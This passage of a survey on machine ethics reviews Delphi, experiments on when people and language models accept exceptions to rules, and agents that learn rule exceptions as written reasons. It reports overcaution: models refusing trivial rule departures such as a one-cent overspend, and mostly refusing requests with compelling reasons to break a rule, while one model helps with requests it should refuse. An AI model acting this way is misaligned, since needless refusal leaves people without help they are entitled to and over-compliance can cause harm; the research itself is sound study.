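The team tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged queries that users had typed into the public demo and that were difficult for Delphi. They took the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial cases, but 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank.

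If both figures are percentage points and q is the share of adversarial queries, the hybrid makes fewer mistakes overall when q exceeds about 35% (3.7q > 2.0(1 − q)). Few systems would face that many adversarial queries. However, approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging whether it is acceptable to mow the lawn late at night, so the hybrid could be worthwhile at a far smaller share.

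It is harder to tell how much the principles contributed. The team chose queries that were difficult for Delphi, which favors almost any system with different weaknesses. Delphi-Hybrid also queries Delphi several times about the same event in different words, which might help even without the principles. The comparison between Delphi and the complete hybrid does not separate these effects from the effect of the principles.

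Jiang and colleagues also used a written text to test Delphi's judgements without overruling them. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of these statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. After further training on 200,000 judgements of queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities, the failure rate fell to 0.7%. Steging and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for legal classifiers.

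### What the graph explains

Jiang and colleagues argue that the graph makes Delphi-Hybrid easier to interpret, because people can trace each judgement to its source and correct a rule they disagree with. The graph shows how the system reached its final judgement from the separate ones, because Delphi-Hybrid calculates its answer from the nodes it displays, whereas Split Up generated its explanations separately. If Delphi rates an event as acceptable but a paraphrase of it as wrong, a reader can see the inconsistency.

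The nodes are less transparent. Delphi's nodes are outputs of a network with 11 billion weights, and the graph contains no reasons for them. GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases. Even a node labelled "do not kill" depends on a neural network, because its rule counts words in text that COMET generated. If COMET's inferences about a poisoning never mention death, the rule may not detect a violation. An inspector could discover this by reading the rule and the inferences, but could not find out why COMET omitted death.

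The rule nodes therefore resemble fact recognition. A principle such as "do not kill" determined only what followed from COMET's text, though its label can give the impression that it decided the matter.

### The objection that a machine should not judge at all

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) consider systems like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy". They reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think. They argue that calling an act wrong is prescriptive, so a program that makes such judgements about new cases inevitably creates and reinforces norms.

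They also object to treating the average opinion as the right one. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anybody can check. Moral questions have no such answer, and a majority can be prejudiced, as majorities in parts of Europe are against Roma. Societies have changed their moral views through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery. A crowdworker can be held accountable for an opinion, but nobody is accountable for a new judgement that a network assembles from thousands of opinions, and the people it affects can do little to contest it.

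In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), the first version of this critique. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating Delphi's outputs as binding would require a further argument. They do not offer one, and they oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people. They answer the charge that conflicting opinions cannot yield a consistent ethics by arguing that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

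The point about conflicting intuitions is sound, though Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts the way those philosophers do. The comparison with a survey is weaker, because a survey reports who answered and how many disagreed, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong". The comparison also fails when another program acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues list guiding agents in a text-based game among Delphi's uses, and a rule engine that lifted a prohibition because of Delphi's output would be using Delphi prescriptively.

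Delphi-Hybrid partly meets the demand for debate, since people can argue about its written principles. They cannot argue in the same way with Delphi's own nodes, which have most of the influence on its judgments. The objection about averages has much less force against a detector that only recognises facts. Whether an ambulance has its siren on is a matter of fact, like the weight of the ox, and anyone at the park gate can check it.

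## How well people and language models judge exceptions, 2022–2026

Delphi's developers took the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer to a hard case. Training or testing a detector on such answers assumes that people mostly agree on when to make an exception to a rule. Since 2022, several groups have examined this assumption by changing one circumstance of a case at a time and asking dozens of people about each version. They have also given the same cases to language models.

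### Cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line, which nearly everybody knows. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read scenarios about people waiting in line at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6), and said whether various people could skip the line. The people at the deli included a customer who had dropped his spoon, one who wanted another soda, and a diabetic who urgently needed sugar.

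Approval varied by degrees. If people had applied a rule with a fixed list of exceptions, nearly everyone would have given the same answer to each scenario. The answers also did not fit one candidate exception, which allows people to skip the line if they do not want what the line is for. That exception would cover the spoon but not the soda.

Participants also rated how skipping would affect the people in the line and the person who skipped, and how people would fare if everyone in the same situation skipped the line. This last rating correlated most strongly with their judgements. The worse the result they imagined, the less likely they were to approve of skipping. Awad and colleagues connect this with contractualism, a family of moral theories based on which arrangements everybody could agree to.

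The benefit to the person skipping had no detectable effect. This is surprising because 88% of people would let the diabetic go first, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours do so. The ratings may have measured urgency badly, since the traveller also gains by skipping.

The researchers represented their findings in a three-layer diagram called a "SEP-net". Features of the scenario, such as the place and the reason for skipping, influence how people rate the effects of skipping. Both the features and the ratings can influence whether people prefer to allow or forbid it. The researchers drew an arrow wherever a statistical test found a dependence. One arrow runs directly from place to preference, because people judged the airport differently from the deli and the bathroom.

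Anyone can read such a diagram, so people can criticise it more easily than a network's weights. But a single SEP-net yields only one preference for each set of ratings, so it can represent one person's view but not the views of a group split 60 to 40. Awad and colleagues also did not test whether the SEP-net predicts judgements about new cases.

### MoralExceptQA

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) turned this line of research into a test for language models, MoralExceptQA. Its 148 short cases cover three kinds of rule. The rule against cutting in line (66 cases) is a convention of particular cultures, while the rule against damaging someone's property (54 cases) is a norm that many cultures share. The researchers invented the third rule, a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing" into the pool (28 cases), so that nobody could have learned its exceptions beforehand.

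In the property cases, a stranger asks a man named Hank to damage his neighbour's property. Only 3% of people thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural to stop the stranger from killing his son. In the camp cases, the ban is meant either to keep splashes off the children's artwork or to keep noise from distracting the children. When the purpose was to protect the art, 32% would let a child jump if the jump made a big splash but no noise.

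Jin and colleagues also proposed MoralCoT, a prompting method based on the contractualist theory. It prompts a model to say what the rule is for, whether this act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, before prompting it for a verdict. They used it with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table gives the main scores. Unlike accuracy, the F1 score heavily penalises a system that rarely gives one of the two answers.

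| System | F1 score | Accuracy | Share of errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forbid | 46.0 | 60.8% | 100% |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 61.3% | 97.7% |
| Delphi with further training | 58.3 | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 67.0% |

Delphi, which had done well on its own test, was hardly more accurate here than a program that forbids everything. MoralCoT made InstructGPT less one-sided, but it raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, well within the variation between wordings of the prompt. InstructGPT did worse than random guessing on the question about the rule's purpose, so it seems unlikely that the gain came from the reasoning the theory describes.

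MoralCoT predicted the split in people's judgments less accurately than a baseline that treated every case alike. Its probability of a "yes" differed from the share of people who answered "yes" by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; revised August 2026) reports a comparable test on newer models. The test uses four rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, and separately varies whether someone violates a rule's text and whether they violate its purpose. For example, if a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise, a guide dog violates only the text and a squawking parrot only the purpose.

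The researchers asked 115 people and several models how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. The researchers also wrote new cases after the first four models' training data ended, to check that the models were not repeating published answers. The rule's text and its purpose both affected people's and models' judgements, on old and new cases. For a later group of small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), the correlation between the model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77.

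That result is much better than InstructGPT's, but the rule's text and purpose agree in half of the cases, and these easy cases raise the correlation. The question is also narrower than the one an exception detector must answer, since someone may think that the ambulance breaks the park rule but should enter anyway.

Older models could match people on familiar cases and still miss a decisive detail. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, but models such as GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost equally.

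### A cent over the limit

A model that can predict other people's judgements may still decide differently when it applies a policy itself. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested this with ten everyday scenarios. Each scenario states a policy and a reason to depart from it, and has six versions of varying severity. Each of 303 people in the United States judged one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each version.

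| Request | People who would grant it |
|---|---|
| Buy flour for $10.01 when a friend set a limit of $10 | 92.3% |
| Run a red light on an empty road to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today to a family whose monthly income is $1 over the limit | 79.1% |
| Take back a shirt that was already torn when it arrived, though returns must be in original condition | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 10.01 miles away when the limit is 10 | 59.6% |
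| Deliver a pizza 25 miles away when the limit is 10 | 9.4% |

The models usually refused, and the size of the violation made little difference. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The newest models compared were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, all from 2025.

Telling the models to use an ethical theory did not reliably help. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, saying that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's by only 4.7 percentage points, from 45.3 to 40.6. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a more specific prompt that tells the model to identify the user's goal and classify the rule before it decides.

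Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, worked better. DiSorbo and colleagues used people's decisions as the examples, either alone or with a short explanation. The figures are the average differences between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on decisions | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios |
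|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

The researchers conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The results for GPT-4o support this, because training on 50 explained answers per scenario worked better than training on 303 unexplained ones. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the two results cover slightly different scenarios. For Gemini, decisions without explanations worked better. The case for collecting explanations is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests, though explanations would also have the advantage that people can read them.

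Either kind of training could have made the models lenient about all violations. DiSorbo and colleagues tested this for the models trained on explanations by shuffling the six versions of each scenario. This worsened the fit to people's answers, so the models had learned something about which violations people tolerate. With 50 people per version, chance alone would make even a perfect model miss the observed rates by up to about 6 points on average, so it can't fully explain a gap of 16 points.

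It is less clear that a detector should copy these answers. The participants were not responsible for the policy, and a welfare officer may not be allowed to ignore an income limit. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might be stricter, and that strictness may be better where exceptions have legal consequences.

Models released in 2026 are also strict, at least when users ask for help breaking a rule. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 such requests with the help of a language model and sent them to systems including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models helped with 22.7% of the requests in which the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason to break it, and with 4.2% of those in which the user had no such reason. Grok 4 was much more willing to help, but it also helped with a third of the requests it should have refused.

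In 57.5% of the cases with a good reason to break the rule, the models discussed whether that reason undermined the rule, but they often still refused. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the automated grader gave too much credit for such discussion. In a hybrid, the rule engine decides what to do, so a model that is too strict as an agent might still be adequate as a detector of exceptions, but Pattison and colleagues did not test this.

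### "Must" and "ought"

A model's judgement can also depend on the wording of the case. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that express no duty and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as expressing an obligation. The added words affected people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

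Some of this is a correct reading of English, since a sentence with "must" usually states a requirement. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. It is more worrying that GPT-4o rated real duties at 0.30 on average when they were stated without a word like "must", while people rated them at 3.11. GPT-4o therefore missed duties that people recognised from the situation alone.

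Four worked examples with reasoning reduced the share of altered everyday sentences that the models classified as obligations from 88% to 28%, averaged over six models. Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone cannot fulfil a duty, and asked whether the duty still applied. The added words made little difference in these scenarios. The bias seems to affect whether a model recognises a norm more than whether it recognises an exception to one. The researchers tested only English.

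Newer models remain sensitive to such wording. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a Grok model that faced no enforcement complied with a regulation every time when it used the verb "expects", 8% of the time when it used "recommends", and never when it used "encourages". The open-weight model GPT-OSS complied every time, whichever verb the regulation used.

The surrounding rules matter as well. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models find fewer violations of a rule when they see it in a list of 57 than when they see it alone. A detector could therefore change its answer about the ambulance because the council had added an unrelated by-law to the prompt. (Written exceptions to exceptions cause separate errors, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) documents with an invented statute.)

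### When the judges divide

Decided cases may not be a better source of training data than the opinions of online volunteers. The legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented lawsuit over a car accident and asked which of two states' laws applied. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedent suggested that this was the state where both parties lived. The judges chose the prescribed law 52% of the time, about the same as random choice.

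In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which chose the prescribed law every time. They caution that not every departure by a judge is an error, since the looser standard allows discretion and judges may depart from the law to reach a just result. Their earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), treats the ability to depart from rules as a strength of human judges.

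However, the judges in the accident case did not favour the more sympathetic party. Their choices followed no obvious pattern, so even if they were exercising discretion, a detector trained on their decisions could hardly have learned to do the same.

Ordinary people's judgements are more regular but still vary with test conditions. Nunes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more to its text when they had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. A detector trained on quick answers would be more lenient towards guide dogs than one trained on delayed ones.

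Small samples add noise. DiSorbo and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept an essay half an hour late than one six and a half hours late, a difference that may well be due to chance. They also had to reorder the versions of several scenarios because people's answers did not follow the intended order of severity.

Judgments also vary with culture, which these experiments barely examine. The participants in MoralExceptQA and in the policy study lived in the United States, and both teams warn against applying the results elsewhere. DiSorbo and colleagues expect that a model trained on their participants' answers would fit people in other regions poorly. That seems very likely for a rule about waiting in line, which is itself a convention of particular cultures.

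When people disagree about a case, no detector can agree with all of them. If 59.6% of people would deliver the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away, a detector can match at most 59.6% of individual answers. Replacing those answers with the majority verdict hides this limit. MoralExceptQA does this for its main scores, so a case with 70% approval counts the same as one with 88%.

The choice of labels also determines what a detector's score means. Suppose a share s of people would grant an exception and the detector outputs p. The usual training error, averaged over everybody's answers, is

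`E(p) = −s·ln p − (1 − s)·ln(1 − p)`

This is smallest when p = s, so training on individual answers pushes the score towards the share of people who would grant the exception. With majority labels, s becomes 0 or 1 and training pushes the score towards that value, so the pizza looks as clear a case as the flour.

Asking a language model the same question many times does not reproduce the disagreement found among people. Even after Nunes and colleagues adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible, the models' answers varied less than people's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models whose preferences are almost fixed where people's are graded. Low variation suits a system that should treat like cases alike, but it makes the model a poor substitute for surveying people.

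In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) keep people's disagreement in the training data. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 scenarios, such as one in which a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night. For each action, their system, COMETH, groups scenarios in which people's answers were divided in similar ways. A language model then lists features that distinguish the groups, such as "armed attacker", and the system learns a weight for each feature. People can read the features and weights, so what the system learns about exceptions is partly readable.

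COMETH matched the most common answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. That baseline is very weak, since random guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. The sample for each scenario was small. The published shares for the farmer (59% support, 24% neutral, 18% blame) correspond to 17 people, so the 59% has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

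A detector that outputs such shares avoids one fault of Delphi, whose answers did not show how many people disagreed. But a score of 0.6 can reflect either uncertainty about the facts or disagreement among people. A better camera image would settle whether a siren is on when the first image is too blurred to tell, but if 60% of people would deliver the pizza, more facts about the order may leave them just as divided. The detector should therefore report its estimate of the share separately from its uncertainty about the facts, so that the system can collect more evidence when the facts are unclear and ask someone with authority to decide when people disagree.

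The rule engine would then need a third outcome besides applying the rule and making an exception. With invented thresholds, it might use

`exception ← share ≥ 0.8`
`refer ← share > 0.2, share < 0.8`

Given the answers that DiSorbo and colleagues collected, this engine would buy the flour, run the red light and decline the delivery 25 miles away. It would refer the cases of the food stamps, the torn shirt and the pizza at 10.01 miles to a person. Wider limits for referral would take more staff time, while with narrower limits the detector would decide more of the cases on which people disagree.

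## Agents that learn exceptions as explicit reasons, 2022–2026

A person who decides a referred case can also say which fact settled it. If a program stores that fact in a new rule, it has learned an exception that people can read. Researchers in Saarbrücken have designed agents that learn from corrections in this way. In an earlier design from Vienna, a rule engine supervised a learning agent, but people had to write every exception beforehand.

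### A theorem prover that supervises an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program gives an agent a positive or negative reward after each action, and the agent gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. A designer can discourage wrong acts by penalizing them, but then somebody has to work out in which situations each act is wrong. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" instead uses SPINdle, the theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, to derive which actions are forbidden in each situation.

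The supervisor can use these conclusions as a filter, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. It can also use them during training, as a penalty:

`penalty(s, a) = −1 if the theory for situation s proves that a is forbidden, otherwise 0`

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which behaviour counts as most compliant, because doubling it doubles every total alike.

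She tested both uses on a small version of Pac-Man, in which eating a blue ghost earns 200 extra points. One norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The table gives averages over 1,000 games.

| Supervision | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 0 |
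| Penalties only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Penalties and filter | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Used alone, the filter prevented violations, but the agent won fewer games because it had never learned to play within the norms. The agent did best when it trained with penalties and the filter caught the remaining violations.

Neufeld then added an exception that explicitly permitted eating the blue ghost. In the small game, the agent trained with penalties went back to eating ghosts, averaging 0.851 per game. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, the same permission had no effect, and the agent ate 0.018 blue ghosts per game, about as few as before. The filter, which applies SPINdle's conclusions directly, let an ordinary agent eat 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, so the rules were correct. But the learner's description of the maze recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their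 colour, so the agent learned from the penalties for eating the orange ghost to avoid both. Once Neufeld added colour to the description, the agent trained with penalties ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

Missing inputs had also limited which exceptions Guarini's network and the RoboCup networks could learn. Here, an agent lacked the inputs it needed to follow an exception that somebody had already written down.

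The penalties also work badly for contrary-to-duty rules. An agent that breaks a norm receives the same penalty whether or not it then follows the fallback rule, so it has no incentive to follow it.

### Corrections that add a rule

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, start with no rules at all. Their example is an agent that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push people in by walking into them on the bridge. It should eventually learn two defaults of the kind Horty proposed, each linking a fact to a type of action:

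`d1: person_on_bridge ⇒ wait`
`d2: person_drowning ⇒ rescue`

A "moral judge" watches the agent and intervenes only when it does something wrong. The judge then states what the agent should have done and which fact was the reason. Suppose the agent has learned both defaults but no priority, and somebody is drowning while another person blocks the bridge. The agent cannot both wait and go to the rescue, so it picks one default at random. If it waits, the judge replies that it should have carried out a rescue because a person was drowning. The program makes two changes:

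1. It adds the default `person_drowning ⇒ rescue`, unless it already has it.
2. It ranks this default above every default that the agent was following at the time.

The result is d2 > d1, so the agent will go to the rescue next time. It has learned a readable, written exception to the duty to wait, which covers drowning.

The second change may settle more than the judge intended, because the agent may have been following other defaults unrelated to the conflict. Also, if one judge ranks d2 above d1 and another does the reverse, the result is no longer an ordering. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research.

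### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this design to almost any AI agent, including one based on a language model. GRACE stores its norms in a reason theory with three parts:

`⟨R, D, <⟩`

R contains the kinds of fact that can be reasons, such as "X is private", where X is a placeholder filled in for each case. D contains defaults that link these facts to types of action, such as "protect X". The sign < stands for the priorities among the defaults.

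Three modules act in turn. The moral module finds the defaults that apply and derives which types of action are permitted. The decision-making module, which is the original AI agent, proposes a concrete action that serves its task. The guard checks whether this action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if not. A moral adviser outside the system, such as a supervisor or a committee of experts, supplies corrections. Only the moral module must reason in explicit logic, so the decision-making module can be a neural network.

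The paper works through an imaginary therapy assistant that begins with two defaults and a priority:

`d1: private(X) ⇒ protect(X)`
`d2: wish(X) ⇒ follow(X)`
`d2 > d1`

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is private, and contains no request. The moral module therefore permits only actions that protect the location. The decision-making module cannot alert the emergency services effectively without disclosing the location, so it does nothing, and the guard allows this.

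The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks what it had permitted. Reporting was not on the list, so the mistake lay in the reason theory and not in the other two modules. It adds a default and a priority:

`d3: foreseeable_harm(X) ⇒ report(X)`
`d3 > d1`

Later the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting takes priority over privacy, as the adviser wanted, but the assistant cannot both report the risk and follow the patient's wish, and there is no priority between d2 and d3. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision-making module must choose one. In the paper, it proposes a phone call to report the risk, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

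The neural network decides the hardest question in the example, which is whether a patient at risk can refuse help. Jahn and colleagues suggest that it might base the decision on how real the danger is, whether an intervention would succeed and what would serve its therapeutic task. This is direct judgement, although the network can choose only between options that a written reason supports. A log of the case would contain both options and the reasons for them, but not why the network chose one of them.

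A missing priority may mean that the adviser considers two reasons equally strong, or that the adviser has never compared them. Letting the network choose the most useful option would be reasonable in the first case, but the moral module cannot distinguish it from the second. GRACE could refer unranked conflicts to the adviser before acting, but the answer might come too late for a patient on the way to the park.

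If the adviser later criticises the network's choice, the moral module gains a priority between d2 and d3 and decides such cases itself from then on. Judgements about exceptions can thus move from the network into written rules one correction at a time, although the first patient of each kind still depends on the network.

The scope of a correction depends partly on incidental details of the case, because GRACE ranks a new default above every default that applied in the case the adviser criticised. Suppose the first message had also said "please call me Sam". That is a wish, so d2 would have applied, and the correction would have ranked reporting above patients' wishes in general. The second message would then have led to a report even if the patient refused an intervention, with no choice left to the network.

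The permitted actions after the second message also have a gap. They include following the wish and reporting the risk, but not protecting the location, because d3 defeats d1 even if the assistant reports nothing. An assistant that followed the wish would therefore no longer have a duty to keep the location private, though nothing would have justified revealing it.

### From a message to a reason

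These derivations all begin with facts such as `foreseeable_harm`, which the system must first find in the patient's words. Jahn and colleagues assign this task to an "update function", which takes in the message and gives the moral module an internal state that includes the message's morally relevant aspects. They do not specify how the function works or how to train it. For free text, it would presumably be a language model.

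The function's formal role is to recognise facts, but identifying "foreseeable harm" is partly a judgement, as is identifying an "emergency" in the park example. "This job is killing me" is usually a complaint, while a patient with a plan may describe it very calmly. If the function misses the risk, d3 does not apply, and the moral module derives a duty of privacy with a readable justification that appears sound.

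A similar problem arises when the guard checks whether a concrete action is of a permitted type. It can look up a phone number, but deciding whether a sentence in a conversation protects a patient's privacy is harder. Jahn and colleagues expect some of these checks to be probabilistic at best. Baum and colleagues avoid both problems in the bridge world by taking as given the facts and the steps that count as a rescue.

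The GRACE paper reports no experiments. It cites two proofs of concept, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, but gives no results for the second.

### Tests on the bridge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the bridge agent and tested it on a seven-by-seven grid. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts. The judge was a program that already contained both defaults and the priority, and the agent had acquired all three after 100 rounds of feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can copy a small set of written rules, but it does not test whether people can teach an agent rules they have never written down.

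The agent used separate neural networks to deliver the parcel, rescue people and predict which steps would push somebody into the water. In 1,000 test rounds, somebody fell in 631 times, and the agent carried out a rescue every time. It pushed 44 people off the bridge, all in the 44 rounds in which its duties conflicted, and in doing so it followed the priority between them.

A rival agent, trained on rewards without any reasons, also carried out every rescue and pushed nobody. It had learned to wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also went to the spot where a person was about to fall and waited there. The agent with reasons could not learn to wait, because it always gave rescue priority, however much time was left.

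Dargasz considers the rival's behaviour a form of overfitting. The judge does not know how long people can stay afloat, and an agent meant for the real world should not rely on the timing of one simulation. She then made drowning random and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the other person in. The table shows the results for the agent with reasons over 1,000 rounds that each began with the conflict.

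| Chance of drowning at each step | Rounds with a successful rescue | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

If waiting one step had cleared the bridge, as in the original simulation, it would have prevented about 76 of the 761 rescues in the first row and about 124 of the 413 in the last, but it would also have kept about 450 people from being pushed in each case. The comparison is rough because the agent could have rescued some of those people after they were pushed, but it is far from obvious that rescue should always come first. The missing exception is something like "wait if there is probably time", and the reason theory contains no facts about time or probability.

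Dargasz acknowledges this limitation but also sees a benefit in it. An agent trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with little moral importance. A fixed priority prevents this. She could not test the rival on the random version, because its training method works only in simulations without randomness.

Other experiments exposed weaknesses in the networks that carry out the duties. In a world with two bridges, a person permanently blocked one. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the filter against pushing never reached its goal, because it kept trying to enter the blocked bridge. When the filter was active during training, the agent reached its goal in all 1,000 rounds and pushed nobody. Neufeld's Pac-Man had likewise played badly when the filter was added only after training.

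Dargasz then moved the person to the other bridge without retraining the agent, which pushed them off 438 times in 1,000 rounds. The network that predicts collisions had not been trained with a person standing there. The default against pushing was still in the reason theory, so reading the theory would not have revealed the problem. After she retrained the prediction and delivery networks, the agent pushed nobody and always reached its goal. The rival had also failed after the move, pushing 195 people and delivering fewer than half of its parcels.

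### Learning how much a reason weighs

A priority ranks one reason above another without measuring the difference between them, so weaker reasons cannot combine to outweigh a stronger one. In the therapy example, privacy and the patient's wish both count against a report, but GRACE never adds them together. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) raises this objection to Horty's theory and proposes numerical weights instead.

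In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier that day, is looking at it. The promise has a weight of 2, your niece's hunger has a weight of 3, and the pleasure either of you would get from the cake has a weight of 2. The theft counts against giving her the cake, with a weight of 3.

`eat:  2 + 2 = 4`
`give: 3 + 2 − 3 = 2`

You should therefore eat the cake. Suppose your mother then releases you from the promise and your niece regrets the theft. The release is an "undercutter", which cancels a reason, much as Horty's `Out` does. The regret, which has weight 2, only weakens a reason.

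`eat:  0 + 2 = 2`
`give: 3 + 2 − (3 − 2) = 4`

Now you should give it to her. This version adds and subtracts weights, and Alcaraz and colleagues also tested three other formulas.

Their program uses a genetic algorithm to learn the weights from cases with known answers. It starts with ten lists of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It then favours the best lists, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random and repeats the process for up to 100 generations.

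The test cases were random structures with no moral content. With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, the program chose the right actions in about 90% to 95% of new cases, depending on the formula. With every weight set to 2.5, the figure was 62% to 73%, so learning the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. The rest of the accuracy came from the structure the program received in advance, which specified which facts are reasons for which actions and which facts cancel or weaken other reasons.

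The exceptions are part of that structure, and people still have to name them. An undercutter with any positive weight completely cancels the reason it targets, so the program has almost nothing to learn about the undercutter. The method can estimate how strongly known considerations count, whereas GRACE's corrections can introduce a reason that nobody had listed.

Accuracy stayed at 90% or more even when each training case had a 40% chance of receiving a random answer. This is encouraging for data from people who make careless mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about data from people who disagree systematically, because their answers would shift the weights in a particular direction.

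### Should priorities stay fixed?

Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what reasons, duties and values have in common across morality, self-interest and other domains. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use it to criticise a reinforcement-learning method that ranks values in a single fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations, they argue, a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare, and a fixed order cannot represent this. They do not discuss GRACE, but a priority such as d3 > d1 is open to the same objection.

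GRACE has a partial answer, because it ranks defaults instead of whole values and a default can have several conditions. After d3, an adviser could add

`d4: wish(no_intervention), only_minor_harm ⇒ follow(no_intervention)`
`d4 > d3`

The patient's wish would then prevail when the foreseeable harm is minor, regardless of the ranking in other cases. Horty's variable priorities would go further, but Baum and colleagues use only his version with fixed priorities. Another answer is to give reasons weights that other facts can raise or lower. In a doctoral thesis, Streit uses such a context-sensitive model to answer philosophical objections to weighing reasons, and then builds a learning agent on it.

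All of these answers require somebody to notice the circumstance that changes the ranking and put it into words. In GRACE, this usually happens after the system has made a mistake. Dargasz's two defaults and one priority don't show how many corrections a therapy assistant would need, or whether the number would ever level off.

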